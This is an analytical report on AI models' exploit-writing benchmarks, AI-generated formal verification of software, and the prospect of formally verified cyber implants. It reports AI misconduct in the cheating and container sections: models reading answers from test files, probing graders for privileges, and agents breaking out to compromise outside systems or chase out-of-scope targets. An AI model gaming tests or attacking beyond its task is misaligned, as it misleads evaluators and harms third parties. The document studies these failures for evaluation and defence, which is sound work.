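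GPT-6 Astra also had a perfect score on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the spring, almost no model had got past the sandbox in this test. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra might have seen the old flaws used in ExploitBench, or discussions of them, during training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on run length.

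The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much GPT-6 Astra had memorized, because the newer test also required exploits against official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all. Lee and Brumley tried to guard against memorization by changing the memory layout between attempts, which makes a copied exploit fail. They could not rule out memorization, however, and they saw models using general techniques from published work, as human experts do. Results on the newer flaws are the better guide to how a model would perform on future patches.

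OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests that came closer to a real attack. GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working exploit chains. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

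Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In May, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, solved four ExploitGym cases. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reported in November that several agents using its successor, GLM-5.3, had solved 157, the same number Mythos Preview solved in the spring. Part of the gain comes from the agents working together, so the matching totals do not show that the models are equally capable. Each exploit cost about $115 with GLM-5.3 and $240 with GPT-5.5, based on the paper's figures for successes per $1,000. A downloaded model has no company-run filter like the one that blocked GPT-5.5.

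In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on recent software instead of a benchmark. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Defenders lose the head start they have in Lohn and Jackson's model if the patch reveals the flaw before users can install the update.

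### Government evaluations and tests that became too easy

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, concluded that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Claude Mythos at finding flaws, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). The post notes that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available.

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at writing exploits on ExploitGym and ExploitBench. This is compatible with the results on finding flaws, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives two further reasons why people disagreed about the model. Some had judged an earlier version, and the UK institute's tests of the April version then changed the assessment. The best models were also already close to full marks on many of the benchmarks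 in use, so a stronger model could hardly score higher. ExploitBench reached that point in September, four months after its release.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that models were becoming too capable for such benchmarks, just before an August 1 deadline for new US testing standards. According to the National Academies' consultation, no measurement framework is widely accepted. Replacing an old benchmark with a harder one shows which current model is strongest but makes it difficult to measure progress over several years.

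### Cheating

Test scores can be inflated if the test environment lets models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% excluding those passes. Explicitly prohibiting cheating and threatening automatic failure reduced the rate at which models cheated from 33.0% to 8.5%.

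Kouremetis contrasts this with an audit by NIST, which houses the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. That figure is a share of all logs, including failed runs, so it is lower than a share of passes would be. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap, so the results probably also depend on the models, whether they had internet access and what each auditor counted as cheating.

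ExploitBench has stricter checks. A submission must work in three rounds with different memory layouts, and 429 submissions received no credit because they relied on a fixed memory address. Lee and Brumley also found 19 cases in which a model tried unsuccessfully to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges.

Containers can also fail to stop agents from harming outside systems. OpenAI describes an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in about half of the runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. ExploitGym's AI judge can refuse credit for an exploit that used the wrong route, but by then the agent may already have caused harm outside the container.

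### Differences from a real attack

No one defends the target in any of the three benchmarks. An ExploitGym agent can crash the program, reset it and try again for two hours, but repeated crashes on a real network might alert the staff. Cheng and colleagues note that real attackers may get only one attempt, which makes a reliable exploit much more valuable. ExploitBench's three rounds partly test for reliability. But Lee and Brumley do not test anything after the exploit, including how an intruder would avoid detection or keep access, and they warn against reading their scores as rates of successful attack.

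Wang and colleagues also tested a narrow range of software that did not include Windows, iOS or Android. They gave each model one attempt and one set of instructions, so more attempts or better instructions could raise the scores. These two limits make the benchmarks understate what a determined attacker could do, although the benchmarks also leave out defenders, which has the opposite effect.

Unknown flaws are mostly absent from the benchmarks, which depend on flaws with a public record. A test of smart contracts, small programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, is a partial exception. Cheng and colleagues gave models the code of 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after January 1, 2026, later than any of the models' training data, without telling them what the flaw was. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. In the simulation it took $35 million, $15 million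 more than the next model. Each model had eight attempts per contract, and contracts are far smaller than a browser or a kernel. Every contract in the test also had a profitable flaw, since thieves had already robbed it.

ExploitGym and ExploitBench provide source code, which SAILOR also required. SRE-Bench instead measures how well a model can work out what a program does from its compiled form. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. Keeping source code private therefore protects software owners less than it did a few months earlier, at least against the strongest model.

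These tests also do not show how much a model relies on its own reasoning about code and how much on analysis tools. ExploitBench gives models a debugger, compilers and versions of V8 that report memory errors. Wang and colleagues provide no specialist tools for analyzing or exploiting flaws, and they think such tools might raise success rates. A few of their agents ran a fuzzer anyway. Neither benchmark compares the same model with and without symbolic execution, or with and without a proof tool.

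ExploitBench comes closest to such a comparison when it varies the software around the model. With OpenAI's agent software, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox for 20 flaws instead of 13, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. The improvement from the software was still much smaller than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's December comparison isolated symbolic execution, but it tested finding logic bugs and stopped before the exploit stage.

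The exploit benchmarks also measure only attack, not defence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on both exploiting and patching, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. OpenAI's agent patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%, and Anthropic's patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three other agents, built by the researchers, did about equally well at both. These results are from May 2025, before exploit scores rose sharply. The AI Cyber Challenge has since shown that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. An exploit is easier to verify, because it either obtains the secret or does not. The equivalent check for a patch would be a proof that no input can trigger the flaw.

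## Experiments in proving software correct with AI

A proof that no input can trigger a flaw would settle whether a patch works, but until recently such proofs took too much labor for almost anyone to produce. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, according to Tolmach and Klaus. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, estimates that verifying it took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. CompCert, a C compiler proven to translate programs faithfully, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

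In February 2026 the essay's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one stage of another compiler correct. The model wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in four days. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand, and at the pace of the seL4 project 7,800 lines would have taken one person about nine months. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's advantage, because it could adapt the author's own published proof of a related stage, and the author explained the underlying reasoning in the few places where it got stuck.

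A blockchain team spent four person-weeks on a proof in July 2025. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the team guesses that coding agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a far larger experiment, run with the formal verification company Theorem. It covered 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continually fuzzing open-source software. The proofs used 239 of the libraries' OSS-Fuzz harnesses (test programs) as entry points.

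A fuzz test already has an expected result, which is that the program finishes without crashing. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic and Theorem restated that result as a theorem about each compiled program, covering every input under 64 MB and also ruling out memory errors and failed assertions. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. The work took a few weeks, but it is hard to estimate the cost from that because many copies of a model can work at once.

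Starting from fuzz tests meant nobody had to trust an LLM to choose the property, because people had already written the tests and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs total 180 million lines. That averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Keles gives a figure of a billion lines for the same project, so the two counts probably include different things. Length is a poor guide to how much a proof establishes. Proofs about machine code need many small steps, and these proofs cover only whether a program ends normally, while seL4's much shorter proof covers everything the kernel does.

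Some of the proofs could not succeed until Claude patched bugs in the code, some of them years old. OSS-Fuzz exists to find this kind of bug, so this is good evidence that proving code correct can find bugs that years of fuzzing miss.

The guarantee applies only to a single-threaded program that contains all its library code, has a fixed memory budget and runs on a model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor design. According to Leip, Anthropic points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips and with a different version of the C standard library. A flaw in the C code would usually show up on both RISC-V and x86, so the RISC-V proofs are strong evidence that the guarantee holds for the x86 versions. They don't prove it, because compilers can translate the same code differently.

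Anthropic is publishing only part of the work. EconoTimes lists proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and trusted components that Anthropic had not released before. The list omits proofs about code that Claude had to patch, which would point attackers to recent fixes that many users had not yet installed. Withholding these proofs protects those users, but outsiders cannot rerun the checker on them and have to rely on Anthropic's account of the patched targets.

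### Proofs for x86 programs and for Signal

x86 is the design that most servers and personal computers use, and it is harder to reason about than RISC-V. Zellic, a security company, began working on it in mid-September 2026 with a partner, V12, and published its first results on October 30. The team proved its theorems in Lean.

Leip explains that much of the difficulty comes before a program's own first instruction. The standard C library on most Linux machines, glibc, does elaborate setup and picks different versions of common functions to suit the processor. Before it starts its real work, a simple program on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as one built on the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used. Comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions with four branches in the RISC-V version, and 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the x86 version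 that Zellic had to reason about.

Zellic's theorem covers complete runs of one such program. Every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck during setup, but the theorem limits what it may do before then, such as what it may print. The theorem assumes that the processor is the specific model in Zellic's test machine and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Zellic presents this as a preview of a method, which it has shown to work on real x86 code but not yet to work cheaply on hundreds of libraries.

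Google DeepMind aimed at a stronger property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) targeted libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

Agents wrote formal specifications of the code under human guidance, and other agents then proved them without help. Lean's checker accepted a proof only if it matched a specification that people had approved. The theorems concern secrecy, such as the guarantee that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

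The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. To accept the proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and describe how 64-bit ARM machine code behaves. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a small command-line program built with libsignal, not the whole library, and that the agents marked roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

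| Target | What the proof establishes | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The code does exactly what its specification requires | ARM | About 20 person-years |
| 239 test programs (Anthropic and Theorem) | Normal exit for every input under 64 MB | RISC-V | A few weeks |
| One program (Zellic and V12) | Every run that gets past setup ends as specified | x86 | About six weeks |
| Signal test program (Google DeepMind) | Secrecy and authenticity of one-to-one messages | 64-bit ARM | Four weeks |

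These times are not directly comparable, because seL4's figure measures human labor and the others measure calendar time. Still, a few weeks is short enough for a project to attempt a proof before a release.

### Scores on standard tests

All these teams chose their own targets, whereas benchmarks give every model the same tasks. Benchmark scores were low in 2025. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave models 161 programming problems in English. For each problem, a model had to write a Lean specification equivalent to a hidden one, then a program, then the proofs. The best models solved one of the 161. On VeriBench, another Lean benchmark from that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that compiled for only 12.5% of the tasks.

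*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models the formal specification, so they had to write only the program and its proof. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to a constraint solver, while in Lean the model has to write out more of the argument.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls per task. Little of the improvement came from better models alone. When Yao repeated the original procedure without extended reasoning, the scores of closed US models stayed about the same. Scores rose sharply when the model could search Lean's library of mathematics and keep working. The rise from 27% to 95% also overstates the progress because the 423 tasks were selected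 from more than 7,000.

Scores are much lower when the model starts from an ordinary problem statement. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) cite a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 on 687 competition problems in Rust, and report 7.8% for their own system, which had more attempts. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), LLMs wrote the specifications that a verifier needs for programs that allocate and free memory, and only 31.4% of the results verified. These tasks also differ from Yao's in language and difficulty, but the gap between 95% and 8% is what one would expect if models now find it harder to state a property than to prove it.

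### What a failed proof means

To prove the copy safe in the running example, a model has to show that any length that passes the faulty check is at most 64. The check only ensures that the length is at most 80, so the model can't finish the proof, and the proof assistant displays the statement that remains unproved. That statement is false for lengths 65 to 80, which are exactly the lengths that pass the check and overflow the buffer.

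Trying to prove software correct is also a way to search for bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 restate one of the company's software kits in formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits had agents spend six months building analysis tools and a Lean model for a new blockchain system before its auditors reviewed the code. The tools exposed a flaw that could have let someone forge signatures and steal funds, and the Lean work produced 95 proofs about the system's core library.

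But a proof can also stop when the program has no bug. Suppose that every message comes from another part of the program that never sends more than 40 bytes. The copy is then safe, but a proof about the copying function alone stops at the same statement until someone proves that limit. The specification might also be wrong, or the model might not have found the argument. This last case was common in Yao's results. GPT-5.4 solved more tasks as its budget grew, so many of its earlier failures were on programs that it could write and prove correct.

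A failed proof attempt becomes evidence of a flaw only when something else confirms it. Running the program on an input that the stuck proof suggests can do this, as can proving the theorem false. Google DeepMind's team used the second method to check its own work. It put two old bugs back into test versions of the Signal code, and EconoTimes reports that machine-checked proofs showed that each bug broke a security theorem. The theorems were therefore strong enough to rule out at least those two bugs.

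The specifications that Anthropic published for its unproved targets are weak evidence for the same reason. Some of those programs may have flaws, and others may be correct but too hard for the prover.

Attackers can also use proof attempts to search for flaws, and they don't need the proof to succeed. If an LLM's formal model of a program is inaccurate, an attacker who relies on it wastes time on false leads, while a defender who trusts it may believe that a flawed program is safe.

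### Specifications that constrain nothing

A proof can be valid and still establish nothing useful. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from research on translating mathematics into Lean. An AI system received the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system's translation declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous.

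The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a theorem from a mathematics handbook. The translation was judged faithful when compared with the original, but a review of the proof found that the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. The project then added a mechanical check that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The check catches contradictory assumptions but not a specification that is merely too weak.

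To measure weak specifications in software, Vempaty and colleagues used a published method in which an LLM, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny and the Dafny verifier checks them. They counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition and how many had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. A postcondition states what must be true when the program finishes.

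| Benchmark | Programs written | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The 98% figure does not measure how many proofs were empty, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification and can accept any answer even if it refers to one. The model was also following the examples in its instructions, which had no postconditions. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" percentage, not the method itself.

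The more reliable finding is that about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checks that every program stays inside its arrays and eventually stops, so it would reject the faulty check in the running example even without a specification. Such a proof resembles Anthropic's no-crash proofs and doesn't show whether the program gives the right answer.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any proof that is not tied to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. The specifications had probably missed part of what the problems asked for, though errors in the tools or the tests could explain some of the failures. These were short exercises with clear instructions, and specifications for a browser or a payment system would have many more opportunities for error.

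A specification can also describe the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus recount a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how a particular database's servers reach agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the database's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. Anthropic, Zellic and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by working from the compiled program, so their proofs were about the code that runs.

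### From a proved program to the one people run

Even a proof about compiled code applies only to that program. The 239 entry points average about two per library, and an application may call the library's functions in an order that no test uses, or from several threads at once. If an application gave the corrected copying code a 32-byte buffer, the check against 64 would let a 50-byte message overflow it. The proof about the test program would remain valid, because that program always supplies 64 bytes.

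The proofs about Signal are limited in the same way. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side channels as outside their scope. Someone who takes over a phone through a flaw in another app can read the messages on its screen, however good the encryption is.

A side channel is a leak through something other than a program's results, such as the time it takes or the traces it leaves in a processor's memory cache. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that guess what a program will do next and start that work early. The processor discards the work when it guesses wrong, but the discarded work leaves traces from which another program can infer secrets. The program's results are still correct, so a proof that covers only results does not rule out the leak. Side channels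 usually require the attacker to run code on the same machine or take precise measurements, which makes them less useful for mass attacks than a memory error in a program that reads messages from the network.

Verified code also has to reach users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, high costs and lack of adoption as the main reasons verification is rare. AI has reduced the cost and can help build the tools, but it does much less to increase adoption.

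### Bugs in verified software

Supporters of formal verification respond to these limits by arguing that the remaining flaws are concentrated in the unproven parts, where defenders can look for them. Several studies provide a way to test this claim.

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers on randomly generated programs. In 2011 they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The bugs they found in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, were in parts that its proof did not cover. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no bugs in CompCert's optimization stage, where all the other compilers had them. Regehr (2026), who took part in that study, discusses a compiler that Claude wrote without a proof. In tests with the same tool, it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs.

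In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate. They found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return wrong results. The bugs arose where the systems broke assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and none was in the proved protocols. The systems were research prototypes, so their unproved parts had probably been tested less than a commercial product's.

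*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent case, in which a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, was fuzzed. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, but no bugs in the proved part of the library.

All three cases fit the reply, but the reply is partly true by definition. A valid proof excludes every violation of its theorem, so any remaining bug must lie in an assumption, in the specification or in code outside the proof. The studies add evidence about how much difference this makes. In CompCert, the proof eliminated a kind of bug that all competing compilers had. The distributed systems still had serious bugs where they exchanged data with the outside world, which is often the first part of a system that attackers can reach.

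The experiments also all assume that the proof checker is correct. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year on average. Researchers worried little about this, because a person was unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident and use it to prove something false, but an AI agent that tries thousands of ways to finish a proof might. Keles notes that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs, and that validating the proofs with a separate tool is becoming standard.

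Experts also spent years writing the specifications for older verified systems, and others reviewed them. Keles thinks AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, while the number of people able to review it has grown far more slowly. When an LLM writes the specification too, there is no proof that it correctly states what the program is for. Vempaty and colleagues' failure rates give some idea of how often such specifications are wrong.

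Developers can help by listing what they did not prove. Bhargavan, who works on verified cryptography, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that his company has begun revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. The Ethereum Foundation, discussing the verification of a virtual machine, argues that even a weak theorem with extra assumptions is useful, because it lets security specialists concentrate on what the proof left out. For the Signal test program, specialists would have to read about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code. That is a lot of work, but a few experts could do it, whereas they could not read all 6.5 million lines of proof.

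## Public evidence on verified implants

An implant is code that an intruder leaves in a system to keep access or cause an effect. The proofs about seL4 and Signal limit what attackers can do to a program, but someone could also formally prove that an implant stays within set limits, such as which machines it acts on and when it stops. An implant with such a proof is a verified implant.

Governments have practical reasons to want verified implants. An implant that crashes its host may expose an operation that took months to prepare. One that damages the wrong machine may start a conflict, because a victim can easily mistake careless damage for a deliberate attack, as *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) points out. Commanders also want to know what a weapon will do before they approve it. According to American Forces Press Service's *DARPA’s Plan X Uses New Technologies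 to ‘See’ Cyber Effects*, the manager of Plan X, a DARPA program for planning cyber operations, wanted to measure the effects of such operations so that the military would understand the collateral damage they could cause.

### What such a proof would promise

Suppose a state wants to disable the machines in one factory and describes them by the equipment they control. A proof could establish the following for every machine the implant might reach:

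*If the implant changes a machine, the machine fits the description.*

The state's leaders want a different guarantee:

*If the implant changes a machine, the machine is in that factory.*

A proof that an implant damages only machines matching a description confines the damage to the target factory only if no machine outside the factory matches. Intelligence officers have to establish that, because no proof about the code can. If the description fits one outside machine in a million and the implant reaches five million of them, it will damage about five wrong machines without violating the theorem. Similarly, a proof that the implant stops on a certain date assumes that the machine's clock is right.

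Ordinary verified software has specification gaps too, but its developers can ask users about their systems. The sponsor of an implant has to work out the details of a system whose owner is trying to keep them secret.

### No known case

No one is publicly known to have formally proved limits on offensive code, either in a real operation or in research, though a little-noticed academic demonstration could exist.

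Public evidence reveals little about what governments have done in secret, since publishing a specification would show the target what the implant looks for. Captured implants would not reveal much either, because the proof stays with whoever wrote the code. Without it, an implant with proved limits would look to an analyst much like one that had been carefully programmed.

The lack of public evidence matters more for claims that verified implants work. No one has publicly tested whether an implant's proved limits hold in a network its makers had never seen. The work of producing proofs was once a good explanation for this, but it is a weaker one now that AI has reduced that work. Criminals probably have little interest in verified implants, because they want reliable code but rarely need to assure anyone that it will spare bystanders.

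### DARPA's plan for verified agents

The nearest public case is a DARPA program to fight botnets, which are large groups of hijacked devices under one intruder's control. Most of these devices belong to neutral third parties. DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) invited bids for autonomous agents that would enter these parties' networks through known vulnerabilities, find the malicious implant and disable it, even if the owners did not know about the infection. The agents would therefore have been implants themselves, although their purpose was protective.

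The program was to run for four years in three phases, with these targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |
| Simulated networks | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The rules of operation were to set an agent's limits, including where it could go and when it had to stop. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, a briefing by the program's manager (Keromytis, 2017), lists the share of code proven correct as a measure of success. When asked, Keromytis said that the networks might include electrical grids and other critical infrastructure, and that the rules would govern whether and how an agent acted there.

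Even at the final target of 95% accuracy, about one identification in 20 would be wrong, and a verified rule to leave hospitals alone would protect only the hospitals that the agent recognized. DARPA anticipated part of this problem and asked bidders for network entry methods that would be safe even on misidentified devices.

DARPA's web page for *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (HACCS) lists the program as complete but gives no results. During the program, a DARPA official told Janes that it was making strides in bringing AI into cyber operations, but did not say how much of the code had been verified. DARPA expected to require some contractors to get its permission before publishing, so the lack of published results is consistent with either success or failure. Keromytis said the technology would go to "operational partners with the appropriate legal authorities"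 and that the legal framework was outside the program's scope.

DARPA had already considered formal methods for planning attacks. Its notice for Plan X, quoted by TheBlaze (2012), called for formal methods to "provably quantify the potential battle damage" of each mission plan. Such a proof would concern a plan and its predicted effects, so it would be only as reliable as the map of the enemy's network. A 2012 news report on Common Dreams described a related goal, a fail-safe that would let operators halt or reroute a strike before it damaged other systems. Experts thought this would be very difficult to build. DARPA's *What is the Plan X program?* lists the program as complete and states that it would not develop offensive technologies or effects.

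In a newer program, DARPA is applying formal models to hidden communication networks to make them more robust and easier to detect. This is a related use of proof in secret operations, but it concerns how messages travel rather than what an implant may damage.

### Stuxnet, NotPetya and restraint without proof

In past attacks, operators have limited the effects of their code without proofs. Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that came to light in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *Stuxnet And Its Hidden Lessons On the Ethics Of Cyberweapons* (Singer, 2015) describes it as global in reach but highly targeted. Copies turned up in Iran, Indonesia, India and the United States, but the destructive part ran only where the equipment matched the configuration at Natanz.

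Whether Stuxnet stayed within its limits depends on how those limits are stated. The public record is consistent with "never destroy equipment outside Natanz" but not with "never run on a computer outside Iran." Unwanted copies impose costs even when they destroy nothing. Rowe, in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, estimates Stuxnet's collateral damage at $2.9 million, about the cost that such estimates assign to a human death. A proof that ruled out only physical destruction would not have ruled out these costs.

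Stuxnet's sponsors also had a selfish reason to avoid damaging other systems. They needed to keep destroying centrifuges over a long period, and such damage could have led someone to investigate. Some accounts hold that Stuxnet was discovered because it spread too far, though others dispute this.

NotPetya, which struck Ukraine in June 2017, had no check comparable to Stuxnet's and wrecked computers in companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. DARPA cited NotPetya as one reason for HACCS. A proof would have helped only if NotPetya's operators had wanted to spare those companies, and we can't tell from the damage alone whether they lost control or did not care.

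Programs with no destructive purpose have also caused disruption. Blaster, a worm from the early 2000s, clogged computers and network links so badly that it interfered with a US railroad's signals and an airline's check-in system. Another worm, Welchia, tried to remove Blaster from infected machines. Keromytis cited Welchia as an example of a counterattack that is feasible in principle but unreliable and unsafe. Restricting which files such worms may change would not be enough, because the harm came from the traffic they generated.

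A proved limit also applies only to the original code. Anyone who recovers an implant can study it and build a version without the limits. IRONGATE, a later piece of malware written by a different group, appears to reuse some of Stuxnet's techniques.

### Legal review of cyber weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The US Defense Department's law of war manual defines an inherently indiscriminate weapon as one that nobody could use in accordance with the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction means directing attacks at military targets and not at civilians, and proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Nearly all weapons fall outside this definition, because an attacker can use them where only enemy forces are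 present.

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin set two conditions for a cyber weapon: its user must be able to direct it at explicitly designated targets, and it must minimize significant harm to everyone else. They concluded that such weapons are possible but require great technical skill and very detailed intelligence. Aitel (2016) objected in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* that their draft treated spying tools and attack tools as one category. The objection matters for a verified implant because limits that suit spying, such as "change nothing", would make an attack impossible.

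A proof could help a reviewer with the condition about targets. It helps much less with harm to others, because much of that harm happens outside the machine the implant attacks. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* finds that indirect effects usually matter more than direct ones in a cyberattack, while the reverse is true of physical attacks.

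A verified implant can still cause unintended harm. It might disable a foreign ministry's mail server exactly as its specification allows, when the health ministry relies on the same server. Partial damage can be worse than destruction, because other computers may be ready for a lost connection but not for false data. A proof that ruled out such harm would need a model of every system that depends on the target. Attackers rarely have such a model, and sometimes the target's owner doesn't either.

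Some of the rules are also hard to state. Countries could label the computers of hospitals and other protected sites so that weapons would avoid them, but an army could put the same label on a military system. An implant might then find both a match for its target and a protective label. A proof could guarantee that the implant follows a given rule for this case, but lawyers and commanders would still have to choose the rule. Proportionality is even harder to state as a theorem, because someone must weigh expected civilian harm against military gain in a particular operation.

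Reinhold and Reuter (2021) note that cyber weapons differ greatly from other arms in how militaries develop and use them, which hinders international regulation.

### Proposals for responsible offense

Adams, Aitel and two co-authors proposed rules in Lawfare, a national security publication, for reducing the harm states do when they break into each other's systems, which they assume will continue. They compare two operations from around the start of 2021. Russian operators who got into thousands of organizations through software from the company SolarWinds disabled almost all of their backdoors without using them. Chinese operators who attacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers left backdoors on hundreds of thousands of machines, with passwords that criminals could easily guess.

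Adams and colleagues consider both operations espionage but only the Exchange operation reckless. They ask states to choose targets carefully, to keep off-limits devices such as medical equipment out of every stage of an operation, and to stop criminals from using what the operation leaves behind. They say self-spreading code should have clear boundaries and a way for its operator to stop it at any time. They also want political leaders to authorize operations, and want records kept so that supervisors can review them.

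The limits on self-spreading code could almost serve as a specification for a verified implant, but Adams and colleagues do not ask for formal proof. They want rules whose violations outsiders can document by analyzing what an operation left behind, as they did with the Exchange backdoors. A formal proof convinces only someone who can see the code, the specification and the assumptions, and no state will show those to its target. Proved limits could therefore reassure a state's own lawyers and commanders but would do little to reassure its rivals.

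### Less harm per attack, or more attacks

Proved limits on an implant could make each operation less harmful, but they may also make operations easier to approve. Acton (2017), in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*, argues that cyber weapons could lower the threshold for using force because they put few of the attacker's own people at risk and are likely to kill fewer civilians than even a careful physical attack. A guarantee of limited harm would strengthen that effect. If proved limits halved the expected harm of each operation and governments then approved three times as many, total expected harm would rise by half.

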